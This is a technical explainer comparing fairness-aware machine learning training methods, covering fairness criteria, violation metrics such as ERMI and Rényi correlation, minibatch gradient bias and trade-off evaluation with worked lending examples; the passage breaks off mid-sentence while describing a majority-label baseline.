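# Comparing fairness-aware training methods: violation metrics, non-binary attributes and targets, gradient estimates and baseline code

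## What fairness-aware training does and what a comparison measures

Fairness-aware training aims to produce machine learning models whose predictions differ less between demographic groups than those of a model trained for accuracy alone. Researchers took it up because models trained on past records of lending, hiring or policing can carry old disadvantages into new decisions. Most methods lose some accuracy when they reduce group differences, so papers rank them by plotting error against a measure of unfairness.

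The standard example is a lender deciding on loan applications. In the version in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), each training example is one person. The features X contain income, payment history and loan amount, and the label Y records whether the person defaulted. Race is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which predictions are compared. Below, S is the sensitive attribute, Y = 1 means the person repays, and Ŷ = 1 means the lender decides to lend.

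Deleting the sensitive attribute S from the data does not solve the problem, because other features often predict S well enough to replace it, as postal code can for race. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, which introduced the FERMI method, Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) removed gender from a census dataset and retrained a simple classifier, which remained highly biased.

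### Three criteria

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, that means equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 2)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires independence only among people with the same true label. Repayers must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must defaulters:

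P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity, from the same paper, applies this requirement only to the advantaged label, here y = 1. People who would repay the loan must have an equal chance of getting it, but those who would default need not.

To illustrate the differences, suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 80 in group 1 and 50 in group 2 who would repay.

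| Lending rule | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to exactly those who will repay | 80 of 80 repayers, no defaulters | 50 of 50 repayers, no defaulters | Equalized odds and equal opportunity |
| Lend to 65 people in each group | 65 of 80 repayers, no defaulters | 50 of 50 repayers, 15 of 50 defaulters | Demographic parity |
| Lend to nine in ten repayers | 72 of 80 repayers, 2 of 20 defaulters | 45 of 50 repayers, 10 of 50 defaulters | Equal opportunity |

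The first two rows show both objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, and it permits a lender to reject good applicants in one group while accepting bad ones in the other. The second rule makes 30 mistakes on 200 people, an error rate of 15%, and no rule with equal approval rates can make fewer.

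Equalized odds avoids both objections, but it relies on the recorded labels, which often can't be trusted. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) observe in *ABCFair* that people usually pursue fairness where they already assume the labels are biased. If past discrimination lowered a group's recorded repayment, a model can satisfy equalized odds perfectly and still pass that discrimination on.

Names and label codings also cause confusion. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity" or "independence", and equalized odds is also called "separation". Which label counts as advantaged depends on the dataset's coding. If Y = 1 meant default, as in the example of Agarwal and colleagues, equal opportunity for good borrowers would apply to people with Y = 0.

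### Where a method intervenes

Researchers sort methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting records or altering features. In-processing changes the training objective or the algorithm. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a separate approval threshold for each group.

Pre-processing works with almost any model, but Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that it can destroy legitimate predictive patterns and often comes without strong guarantees about how much accuracy is lost. Group thresholds need no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding, which Defrance and colleagues consider often infeasible. In-processing needs control over training, but many in-processing methods don't require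 the applicant's group at that point.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) divides in-processing methods into implicit and explicit ones. Implicit methods train an adversary, a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the first model's internal computations, and train the first model to make those predictions fail. Explicit methods include a measure of unfairness in the training objective.

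Researchers disagree about whether in-processing is worth the extra effort. Lowy and colleagues say it generally gives better trade-offs, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing cannot always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds. But Defrance and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Cruz and Hardt found that neither pre-processing nor in-processing improved on post-processing with group thresholds, provided the thresholds were applied to a sufficiently good classifier. Much seems to depend on the model the thresholds are applied to.

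### Penalties, constraints and the trade-off curve

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(θ) its average loss on the training data (a smooth stand-in for error), and V(θ) a violation metric, a number that is zero when the model satisfies the chosen criterion and grows as the model departs from it. The penalised form of the problem is

minimise L(θ) + λ · V(θ)

where the fairness weight λ ≥ 0 sets the price of unfairness. FERMI has this form, with a measure of statistical dependence called ERMI as its V. The constrained form is

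minimise L(θ) subject to V(θ) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest violation that the lender will tolerate.

For the invented applicants, one can work out the result by hand if the lender knows exactly who will repay and V is the gap in approval rates. Approving exactly the applicants who will repay gives a gap of 0.30 and no errors. Each percentage point taken off the gap adds one wrong decision per 200 applicants, so the lowest error the lender can reach under a limit δ is 0.15 − δ/2, for δ up to 0.30. The lowest error is 10% at a limit of 0.10, and the 15% found above at a limit of zero. Plotting these pairs of violation and error for all values of δ in this range gives a trade-off curve, which here is a straight line.

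Sweeping λ over the same problem gives a different result. The lender now minimises 0.15 − g/2 + λg, where g is the gap. The best gap is the full 0.30 for any λ below one half and zero for any λ above it, so the sweep jumps from one end of the line to the other. Penalising the squared gap instead restores the points between. The best gap is then 1/(4λ) once λ exceeds about 0.83, which gives 0.10 at λ = 2.5 and 0.05 at λ = 5. Because the same λ has different effects under different penalties, comparing two methods at equal λ is pointless, so papers compare the pairs of error and violation that each method reaches.

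Standard optimisation theory links the constrained and penalised forms. Agarwal and colleagues attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the weighted violations to the error, much as a penalty would. Their algorithm raises the multipliers on violated constraints as it runs, whereas a user of the penalised form fixes λ in advance and sees the resulting violation only after training.

That difference is the main argument for constraints. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) repeat Cotter and colleagues' argument that good penalty weights vary with the dataset, while a practitioner can state a limit directly. However, constraints make the optimisation problem harder. Approval rates also change in jumps as parameters change, so they provide no useful gradient. Kliachkin and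 colleagues therefore limit differences in average loss between groups instead, which means their δ does not cap the gap in approval rates.

Even when δ does concern approval rates, its meaning needs to be checked against the code. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, documents an implementation in the AIF360 toolkit where the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound that the user passes in. The factor of two arises because the formulation of Agarwal and colleagues compares each group with the overall rate, so one group may be a full bound above that rate and another a full bound below it.

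Drawing a curve for an in-processing method takes a lot of computation because, as Sakata and Fukuchi stress, each new value of the trade-off parameter typically requires retraining the model. Lowy and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 10,000 in their experiments with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and from 0 to 100 in those with non-binary targets. A published curve comes from a finite set of such runs, evaluated on test data, so it can miss good settings between the values tried.

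### Minibatches and unbiased gradients

Computers solve these problems by small steps. The gradient of the objective, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters a little way against the gradient lowers the objective. Since L is an average over all n training examples, computing its gradient exactly means visiting every one of them for a single step. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full average with one over a small random sample, the minibatch B. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the update, which in the present notation is

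θ ← θ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in B

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and α is the step size. With 32,000 training examples and minibatches of 64, each step needs one five-hundredth of the work. For large models the choice is hardly free, because memory limits how many examples fit into one step.

A minibatch gradient almost never equals the full gradient, but the standard theory assumes that it is an unbiased estimate. An estimate g is unbiased if its mean over all the random draws equals the gradient of the stated objective, E[g] = ∇L(θ). Suppose a model with one parameter has gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 12 on four examples. The full gradient is their mean, 6. The six possible minibatches of two have gradients of 3, 4, 7, 5, 8 and 9, and their mean is also 6. The same holds for any average of per-example losses, so unbiased estimates are usually easy to obtain, as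 Chen and Luss (2018) note in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*. "Unbiased" has its statistical meaning here and is unrelated to social bias, as Lowy and colleagues also point out.

Other quantities lack this property, and Chen and Luss give the variance as an example. If one draws N values and computes their average squared distance from their own mean, the result is on average (N − 1)/N of the true variance. With N = 2 the estimate is on average half the true variance, and with N = 64 it is on average less than 2% too low.

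A fairness penalty can have the same problem, because a gap between group approval rates is not an average of one term per person. For example, a minibatch of one applicant contains only one group, so there is no gap to compute. A minibatch can therefore give an unbiased gradient estimate for the loss term of a penalised objective but a biased one for the fairness term.

### What "A beats B on Adult" leaves open

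Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B on Adult, the census dataset from which Lowy and colleagues removed gender. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with about 32,000 people for training and 16,000 for testing. "Beats" can mean exactly what Sakata and Fukuchi call dominance, where one model is at least as good as another on both accuracy and violation and strictly better on one of them. Even with that definition, the claim leaves out most of what a reader would need.

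A comparison of fairness-aware training methods needs to name its metric, because success on one metric doesn't guarantee success on another. Lowy and colleagues, for example, drew separate plots for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity on the Adult dataset. Defrance and colleagues add that a method that can optimise a criterion directly will likely have an advantage over one that can't, so a fair comparison is possible only on criteria both support. It also matters whether the metric uses hard predictions (the final yes or no) or soft ones (the model's probabilities).

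The groups are also unspecified. The Adult dataset records gender as two groups. Adding race creates more, and a model can treat women and men alike, and each race alike, while still disadvantaging black women. The target in Adult, income above or below $50,000, has only two values, so a method that does better on it may not do better on problems with five classes.

Batch size can change how methods rank in a comparison. In the 2021 experiments of Lowy and colleagues, the methods competing with FERMI did no better at a batch size of one than a trivial procedure that randomly replaces the model's outputs with the majority label. A ranking obtained using the whole dataset at every step may not hold for small minibatches, and vice versa.

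The comparison also depends on whose code produced B's curve. That code may come from B's authors, from a toolkit with different default settings, or from a version that A's authors wrote or extended. The FERMI paper's table of rival methods has a column for whether each method's released code handles non-binary targets and attributes, and most of the entries are crosses.

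## How to measure the violation

Almost no trained model satisfies demographic parity exactly, so comparing models requires measuring how far each one is from it. Lowy and colleagues list eight kinds of measure researchers have used. Most are zero when the prediction is independent of the group, but when two models both violate parity, different measures can rank them in opposite orders.

Two invented lending models serve as test cases. Model A has two groups of applicants of equal size and approves 60% of one and 40% of the other. Model B approves 90% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and 50% of everyone else. Below, p_s is the share of applicants in group s, r_s is that group's approval rate, and r is the overall approval rate, which is 0.5 for A and 0.504 for B.

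### Gaps between approval rates

The simplest metric is the rate difference, the highest group approval rate minus the lowest:

max r_s − min r_s

The rate difference is 0.20 for model A and 0.40 for model B. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how common approval is. A difference of 0.01 matters little when the approval rates are 51% and 50%, but when they are 2% and 1%, one group is twice as likely to get a loan.

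The rate ratio, min r_s / max r_s, separates those two cases (0.98 against 0.50). The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses this ratio in its 80% rule, described in *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022), which requires the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Model A has a ratio of 0.67 and model B has one of 0.56, so both fail. However, the ratio depends on which outcome one counts. Approval rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.50, but the corresponding rejection rates of 98% and 99% have a ratio of 0.99.

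*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) instead compares each group's rate r_s with the overall rate r and uses the largest value of |r_s / r − 1|. Dividing by the overall rate stops a model from lowering its violation just by approving fewer people in every group. The metric is 0.20 for A and 0.79 for B.

The conditional L-infinity violation also compares groups with the whole population, but by subtraction:

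max over s and y of |P(Ŷ = y | S = s) − P(Ŷ = y)|

Lowy and colleagues report the conditional L-infinity violation in most of their experiments. It is 0.10 for A and 0.396 for B. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it equals the rate difference multiplied by the larger group's share, so it lies between half the rate difference and the full difference. The two metrics can therefore rank violations in opposite orders. Two equal groups with a rate difference of 0.30 have a conditional L-infinity violation of 0.15, whereas a 1% group that differs from the rest by 0.20 produces a violation of 0.198.

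There is also a joint version, which Lowy and colleagues define in the same appendix:

max over s and y of |P(Ŷ = y, S = s) − P(Ŷ = y) · P(S = s)|

Each group's deviation is now weighted by the group's size, which gives 0.05 for model A and 0.004 for model B. Among 10,000 applicants, this means that model A approves 500 more people from the favoured group than it would at the overall rate, and model B approves about 40 more. Since both versions are called "L-infinity", a reader has to check which formula a paper used.

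Metrics for equalized odds and equal opportunity compute the same quantities among people with the same true label, then combine the results across labels. Lowy and colleagues average the results, weighting each label by its frequency, which can hide a large gap on a rare label. Suppose 5% of applicants would default. Among these defaulters, two groups of equal size have approval rates 0.40 apart, while among repayers the groups have equal rates. The conditional L-infinity violation is 0.20 for defaulters and zero for repayers. The weighted average is 0.01, while the maximum over labels is 0.20.

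None of these numbers shows which group is worse off. In model B the small group is favoured, but if the lender approved 10% of it instead of 90%, only the rate ratio would change much, from 0.56 to 0.20.

### Measures of statistical dependence

Demographic parity is a statement of independence, so it is natural to measure its violation with a general measure of dependence. Shannon mutual information is the best known:

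I = Σ P(y, s) · ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) · P(s)) ], summed over predictions y and groups s

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the model's decision. Knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group by the same amount. With natural logarithms, the mutual information is 0.020 for A and 0.0036 for B.

ERMI, the penalty in FERMI, replaces the logarithm with the ratio itself:

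ERMI = Σ P(y, s)² / (P(y) · P(s)) − 1

For a yes-or-no decision this simplifies to

ERMI = Σ p_s · (r_s − r)² / (r · (1 − r)), summed over groups s

which is the share of the variance in decisions that group membership accounts for. In model A both groups deviate from the overall rate by 0.1, so ERMI is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. In model B the small group's deviation of 0.396 enters with a weight of only 0.01, and ERMI is 0.0063.

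The weight p_s makes ERMI insensitive to what happens to small groups. If model B approved every member of the small group, its ERMI would still be only 0.0099, a quarter of model A's. The denominator also makes ERMI larger when approvals are rare. For two groups of equal size, approval rates of 2% and 1% give an ERMI about 17 times as high as rates of 51% and 50%.

Rényi correlation, also called maximal correlation or HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, starts from ordinary correlation. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, define it as

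ρ = sup E[ f(Ŷ) · g(S) ]

where f and g assign numbers to predictions and groups so that each has mean zero and variance one. In other words, it is the highest correlation one can obtain by choosing the numbers freely. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses fixed numbers and can miss strong dependence. Suppose three equal groups with codes 1, 2 and 3 have approval rates of 30%, 60% and 30%. The Pearson correlation between code and approval is zero, while the Rényi correlation is 0.29. As *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also notes, Rényi correlation is zero only if the two variables are independent.

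When predictions and groups take finitely many values, the Rényi correlation ρ can be computed without searching over f and g. Baharlouei and colleagues use Witsenhausen's 1975 result that ρ is the second-largest singular value of the matrix Q with entries P(y, s) / √(P(y) · P(s)). For model A, Q has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its singular values are 1 and 0.2, and ρ is 0.2. For model B, ρ is 0.08.

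The same matrix links Rényi correlation to ERMI, which is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the first. If there are only two outcomes or only two groups, just one such value remains and ERMI equals ρ². With more groups and more outcomes, ERMI can exceed ρ². Suppose there are three equal groups and three outcomes, and each group receives a different outcome with probability 0.467 and the other two with probability 0.267 each. Q then has two singular values of 0.2 after the first, so ρ is still 0.2 but ERMI is 0.08, twice its value for model A. ERMI is higher because it includes every pattern of dependence, whereas ρ measures only the strongest. However, ρ never exceeds 1, while the maximum of ERMI grows with the number of groups and outcomes, which makes ERMI values from different datasets hard to compare.

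Estimating these quantities is harder when scores or attributes are continuous. *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* argues that methods based on mutual information and Rényi correlation then rely on bounds, matrix decompositions or trained neural networks, and that the estimates may be too unreliable to rank algorithms by bias. This is much less of a problem for a small table of decisions and groups, where one can compute every metric above directly from counts.

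### One pair of models, two rankings

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Rate ratio (1 is parity) | 0.67 | 0.56 | A |
| Largest relative deviation from the overall rate | 0.20 | 0.79 | A |
| Conditional L-infinity violation | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| Joint L-infinity violation | 0.05 | 0.004 | B |
| Shannon mutual information | 0.020 | 0.0036 | B |
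| Rényi correlation | 0.20 | 0.08 | B |
| ERMI | 0.04 | 0.006 | B |

The metrics in the table differ in whether they account for group size. The first four compare rates, so a group of 1% counts as much as a group of 50%. The last four use joint probabilities, so a large gap in a tiny group adds little to the measured violation.

Both rankings are reasonable. A regulator who must protect even very small groups would want a rate metric, because members of the small group in model B face very different odds from everyone else. Someone who asks how many decisions in total depend on group membership would rank B as fairer. But if a paper reports only one kind of metric, readers can't choose between these views, and when groups differ greatly in size, that choice can determine which method ranks best.

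Rate metrics are noisy when a group has only a handful of people. Taking the maximum over many small groups picks out the noisiest estimates, and combining several attributes makes this problem worse.

### What a small ERMI guarantees

One of Lowy and colleagues' arguments for ERMI is only partly right. They argue that ERMI is an upper bound on the other common metrics, so a model with a small ERMI must also have a small violation by any of them.

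The stated bound holds for mutual information: Shannon mutual information is at most ERMI. For model A, mutual information is 0.020 and ERMI is 0.04. When dependence is weak, mutual information is roughly half of ERMI. The joint L-infinity violation is at most the square root of ERMI, which gives limits of 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, well above the actual violations of 0.05 and 0.004.

The conditional L-infinity violation, the metric in their plots, is a harder case. Lowy and colleagues prove that

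conditional L-infinity ≤ (1 / p_min) · √ERMI

where p_min is the share of the smallest group. For model A the limit is 0.40, four times the true value. For model B it is about 8, which is no limit at all, since two rates can never differ by more than 1.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof and not from ERMI. The simplified formula for ERMI is a sum of non-negative terms, one per group, so each term is at most the total. Rearranging a single term, and using the fact that r(1 − r) never exceeds one quarter, gives

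conditional L-infinity ≤ ½ · √(ERMI / p_min)

The same bound holds for more than two outcomes. It gives 0.14 for model A and 0.398 for model B, close to the true values of 0.10 and 0.396.

Even this tighter version weakens for rare groups. To guarantee a conditional L-infinity violation of at most 0.05, ERMI must be no higher than 0.005 if the smallest group is half the population, and no higher than 0.0001 if it is 1%. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight in general but say that this does not matter in practice, because a small enough ERMI still guarantees that the other violations are small. This is mathematically true, but a user stops at some finite fairness weight, and the ERMI reached there may be far too high to guarantee anything about a small group.

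The claim about Rényi correlation contains an error. Lemma 2 of the FERMI paper states that ρ ≤ ERMI, with equality when there are two groups. Model A contradicts both parts, since its Rényi correlation is 0.2 and its ERMI is 0.04. In fact the inequality fails for every model with two groups unless ρ is exactly 0 or 1, because ERMI is then ρ², and the square of a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than the number. The correct statement is

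ρ² ≤ ERMI

The slip seems to come from Lemma 5, where Lowy and colleagues give the second eigenvalue of QᵀQ as ρ. The eigenvalues of QᵀQ are the squares of Q's singular values, so the second eigenvalue is ρ².

Lowy and colleagues credit Lemma 2 to *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019). Mary and colleagues proposed Rényi correlation as a fairness measure and described their training penalty simply as an upper bound on it. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) gives the inequality in squared form.

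The error has little effect on FERMI itself, because the algorithm minimises ERMI directly and never uses the lemma. FERMI and the method of Baharlouei and colleagues still have the same objective when groups and labels are binary, since the latter penalises ρ² and not ρ. But the guarantee is weaker, because an ERMI of 0.01 limits the Rényi correlation to 0.1, not to 0.01.

### Distances between score distributions

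Many models output a score, and the lender then chooses a threshold. Two groups can have equal approval rates at one threshold and very different rates at another, so some researchers compare whole distributions of scores. Let F₁(τ) be the share of group 1 with a score of at most τ, and F₂(τ) the same share for group 2. Rychener and colleagues define demographic parity through the Kolmogorov distance:

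max over τ of |F₁(τ) − F₂(τ)|

This is the largest rate difference that any single threshold could produce. One can also take the area between the two cumulative curves:

∫ |F₁(τ) − F₂(τ)| dτ

For scores between 0 and 1, the area is the average rate difference over all thresholds. Squaring the difference before integrating gives the squared L² distance, which weights large differences more heavily.

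Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two scores are. If R and R′ are scores of two random members of group 1, and T and T′ are scores of two random members of group 2, then

MMD² = E[k(R, R′)] + E[k(T, T′)] − 2 · E[k(R, T)]

MMD is large when scores resemble others from the same group more than they resemble scores from the other group.

The metrics give different results if, for example, everyone in group 1 scores 0.6, while half of group 2 scores 0.3 and the other half 0.9. The average score is 0.6 in both groups, so comparing averages shows no violation. But at a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves all of group 1 and half of group 2, and at a threshold of 0.7 it approves nobody in group 1 and half of group 2. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.5 and the area between the curves is 0.3.

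MMD depends on the kernel. If k is the product of the two scores, MMD reduces to the difference in averages and is zero here. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, MMD² is about 0.35, and with a width of 3 it is below 0.0001. MMD values from papers that use different kernels are therefore not comparable. Baharlouei and colleagues point out a related problem with another kernel measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can be zero despite strong dependence. They concede that suitable ("universal") kernels alleviate the problem, but these may require too much computation to be practical.

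The Kolmogorov distance has the opposite fault, because it can be large when the groups' scores barely differ. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.500 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.501, the distance is 1, its maximum, while the area between the curves is 0.001. But the area gives thresholds that no lender would use the same weight as all others. If the lender has already fixed a threshold, the rate difference at that threshold is more relevant than either measure.

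Rychener and colleagues interpret such distances more generally. Each distance corresponds to a family of utility functions, which assign values to scores, and a model is unfair if the two groups' expected utilities differ for at least one function in the family. On this view, choosing a distance means deciding whose valuations count. They prefer the squared L² distance and squared MMD partly because both allow unbiased gradient estimates from minibatches. Their formulation covers two groups, so using it with more groups requires choosing which pairs to compare.

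### Hard and soft predictions

When a rate metric uses soft predictions, it replaces each group's approval rate with the group's average predicted probability. The resulting difference between groups can be smaller or larger than the one computed from hard predictions. Suppose a model gives everyone in group 1 a probability of 0.55 and everyone in group 2 a probability of 0.45. The soft difference is 0.10, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves all of group 1 and none of group 2, so the hard difference is 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 instead, the soft difference is 0.30, but the lender approves everyone and the hard difference is 0.

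The gap between soft and hard predictions also appears with real data. Defrance and colleagues trained a model without any fairness method to predict public health insurance coverage from census data. They measured the violation as the largest relative deviation of either group's rate from the overall rate, and found 0.046 for soft predictions and 0.11 for hard ones. Under a limit of 0.05, the same model would have passed with soft predictions and failed with hard ones.

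Since hard decisions give no useful gradient, training almost always relies on soft predictions. Buyl and colleagues warn that statistics computed from probabilities only approximately verify criteria defined for hard decisions. FERMI computes ERMI from the model's probabilities. The result is exact if the lender draws each decision at random with the stated probability, but it can be badly wrong if the lender applies a threshold. For example, if two groups are the same size and the model gives everyone in one a probability of 0.55 and everyone in the other 0.45, the soft ERMI is 0.01. After thresholding at 0.5, it is 1, the highest value possible for two groups.

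Whether to report the violation for hard predictions or for scores depends on how people will use the output. Most fairness definitions concern decisions, which favours hard predictions. But Defrance and colleagues point out that a human decision-maker may see the score itself, especially when the stakes are high, and in that case the score should satisfy the fairness criterion.

In the same benchmark, which methods scored well depended on whether hard decisions or soft outputs were evaluated. Error Parity, a post-processing method that sets a separate threshold for each group, matched the untreated model's accuracy of 78.8% in the two-group setting when the benchmark scored hard decisions. For soft outputs, the benchmark measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Error Parity's AUROC was about 69.5%, against 81.2% for the untreated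 model. A penalty from the *FAIRRET* framework that works on probabilities lost no AUROC at any violation limit. Part of Error Parity's drop probably comes from the performance measure rather than a worse trade-off, because outputs of only zeros and ones cannot rank people who receive the same decision.

### The penalty trained on and the metric reported

A trade-off plot can show a different violation measure from the one the method minimises during training. Lowy and colleagues train FERMI to minimise ERMI but report L-infinity violations because, they explain, researchers use those more widely. FERMI is therefore not evaluated on the exact quantity it minimises, which removes one possible source of favouritism.

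The mismatch matters less when there are only two groups. With two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a fixed overall approval rate, ERMI is proportional to the square of the difference between the groups' approval rates, and conditional L-infinity is proportional to the difference itself, so lowering one lowers the other. FERMI's main experiments on the Adult dataset, which compare men and women, are of this type, so the metric they report is close to what FERMI optimises.

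ERMI tracks the rate difference less closely when there are many groups of unequal size. Halving the rate difference lowers ERMI by 0.03 in model A but by less than 0.005 in model B, so an ERMI penalty with the same fairness weight acts much more strongly on the gap between large groups. A conditional L-infinity score, however, may depend entirely on the smallest group. Lowy and colleagues tested this setting on the Communities and Crime dataset, where they combined up to 18 binary attributes. FERMI still had the best reported trade-offs there, but the bounds on ERMI can hardly explain the result. The method of Mary and colleagues, which has the same ERMI objective, faced the same mismatch between penalty and score.

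A harder problem arises when only some of the methods can optimise the reported metric. Buyl and colleagues compared their penalties with three baselines on four fairness criteria. They could train their penalties for each criterion and for several sensitive attributes at once, whereas the baselines pursued only independence between the output and a single attribute. Buyl and colleagues report that the baselines did worse, "as expected". They also measured violations on the single attribute that the baselines could handle, and their penalties still did better. This second comparison is more informative about the quality of the methods, although it still scores the baselines on criteria they were not trained for.

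A method can sometimes do well on a fairness measure it cannot target. Defrance and colleagues found that LAFTR and Prejudice Remover reached efficient trade-offs on equal opportunity, which neither method can target. They suggest that these methods reduce bias at a "deeper" level. Another possible reason is that equal opportunity and demographic parity overlap heavily on some datasets, so improving one also improves the other.

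Whether it is fair to score methods on a metric that only some of them can optimise depends on the claim being made. A lender who must limit violations of equal opportunity should score every method on equal opportunity, and a method that cannot target it is less suitable for that job. But a claim that one training algorithm is better than another needs a metric that all of the algorithms can optimise, or one that none of them optimises.

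To test a penalty by itself, one can hold everything else fixed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) does this by replacing its proposed penalty with Rényi correlation, mutual information or distance covariance in the same training objective. This does not isolate the metric completely, because the Rényi version needs a neural network to estimate the correlation. A poor result could come from the estimate rather than from the choice of Rényi correlation as the penalty.

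FERMI's own results on Adult show that estimation can have a large effect. With two groups and two labels, FERMI and the methods of Mary et al. and Baharlouei et al. share the same population objective, yet FERMI reached lower error at the same violation, even when every method used the full dataset at each step. The difference must come from how each method estimates the penalty and solves the resulting optimisation problem, because the choice of violation metric cannot explain it.

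## How to compare accuracy and fairness together

Even with an agreed violation metric, two trained models often can't be ranked, because each has two scores, error and violation. Suppose method A reaches an error of 16% at a violation of 0.05, and method B reaches 15.5% at 0.09. Each model is better on one score, so neither dominates. The scores also depend on the fairness weights that the researchers happened to choose. With a larger weight, B might reach a violation of 0.05 at an error of 15.8%, which would make it better than A at that violation level, or at 17%, which would make it worse.

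### Reading two curves

Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids relying on a single weight. A method's Pareto front is the set of its models that no other model from the same method dominates. If, for each model on method A's front, method B has a model that dominates it, B is the better choice whatever violation the user can tolerate. Lowy and colleagues report this kind of result for FERMI against every other method they tested on Adult.

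Often neither method dominates the other, because their curves cross or cover different ranges. For example, Sakata and Fukuchi compared their own method, GFB, with FairBiNN, which trains some layers of a neural network for accuracy and others for fairness. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, FairBiNN reached lower violations, but GFB was often more accurate in the range both methods covered.

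A user with a fixed limit on the violation only needs the error at that limit. If no model has exactly that violation, the user can draw a straight line between the two nearest models and read off the error. This is valid for rate differences because a lender could reach the line's midpoint by tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which of the two models to use. The error would then be the average of the two models' errors, and the rate difference would be at most the average of their rate differences.

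The weakness of this reading is that someone has to choose the level. If A has the lower error at 0.05 and B has the lower error at 0.10, researchers who have already seen the curves can choose the level that favors the method they prefer. It is safer to fix the level in advance or to report several levels.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume summarizes an accuracy-fairness curve as one number. It is measured from a reference point that is worse than every model on both scores. Each model and the reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, so a larger value is better.

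Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume. Its reference point lies at the opposite corner, better than every model on both scores. The rectangles stretch from that point to the models, so a model with high error and high violation spans a large rectangle, and a smaller inverted hypervolume is better.

Suppose both scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Method A has one model, which scores 0.4 on both. Method B has two extreme models, one with error 0 and violation 1, the other with error 1 and violation 0. The result depends on where the reference point lies:

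| Reference point (both scores) | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 1.50 | 1.21 | 1.25 |

Moving the reference point further away reverses the ranking, because a distant reference point gives more credit for extreme models.

Unlike the hypervolume, the inverted form can change when a dominated model is added. If A also had a model scoring 0.9 on both, its hypervolume would stay at 0.51, since A's first model dominates the new one. With a reference point at −0.11, its inverted hypervolume would rise from 0.26 to 1.02.

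Sakata and Fukuchi rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across all methods and seeds, then place the reference point 1/(N − 1) beyond the worst corner, where N is the largest number of non-dominated models that any method produced in one run. Each method had ten trade-off settings, so N − 1 was at most 9. When they varied N − 1 from 2 to 80, the rankings stayed the same on Adult and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and changed only slightly on the other two datasets. This test did not vary the rescaling. Adding one very poor method would stretch the scale and change every other method's hypervolume, so values from different papers are not comparable.

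On UTKFace, FairBiNN had a better hypervolume than GFB (0.888 against 0.858) but a worse inverted hypervolume (0.258 against 0.101). The same happened on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Which measure matters more depends on how the user will choose a model. A lender who trains ten models and keeps the best one loses only computing time on the poor ones. Someone who adjusts the trade-off after deployment, without testing every setting, may end up using a poor model.

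Adding a model to a set never lowers either hypervolume. Running a method at more settings can therefore improve its score on the standard form and worsen its score on the inverted one, so a comparison requires the same number of settings for every method.

### The majority-label baseline

A method can outperform every method it is compared with and still be poor if the others are worse than a trivial procedure. Lowy and colleagues therefore include a naive baseline, which takes a model trained only for accuracy and, with probability p, replaces its output with the majority label, regardless of who the person is. On Adult, the majority label is an income of at most $50,000.

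Let r_s be the share of group s for which the original model predicts a high income. After the replacement, that share is (1 − p) · r_s, so every difference between groups shrinks by the factor 1 − p. The error is a mixture of the original model's error E₀ and the error E_maj of always giving the majority label. With V₀ as the original violation, this gives

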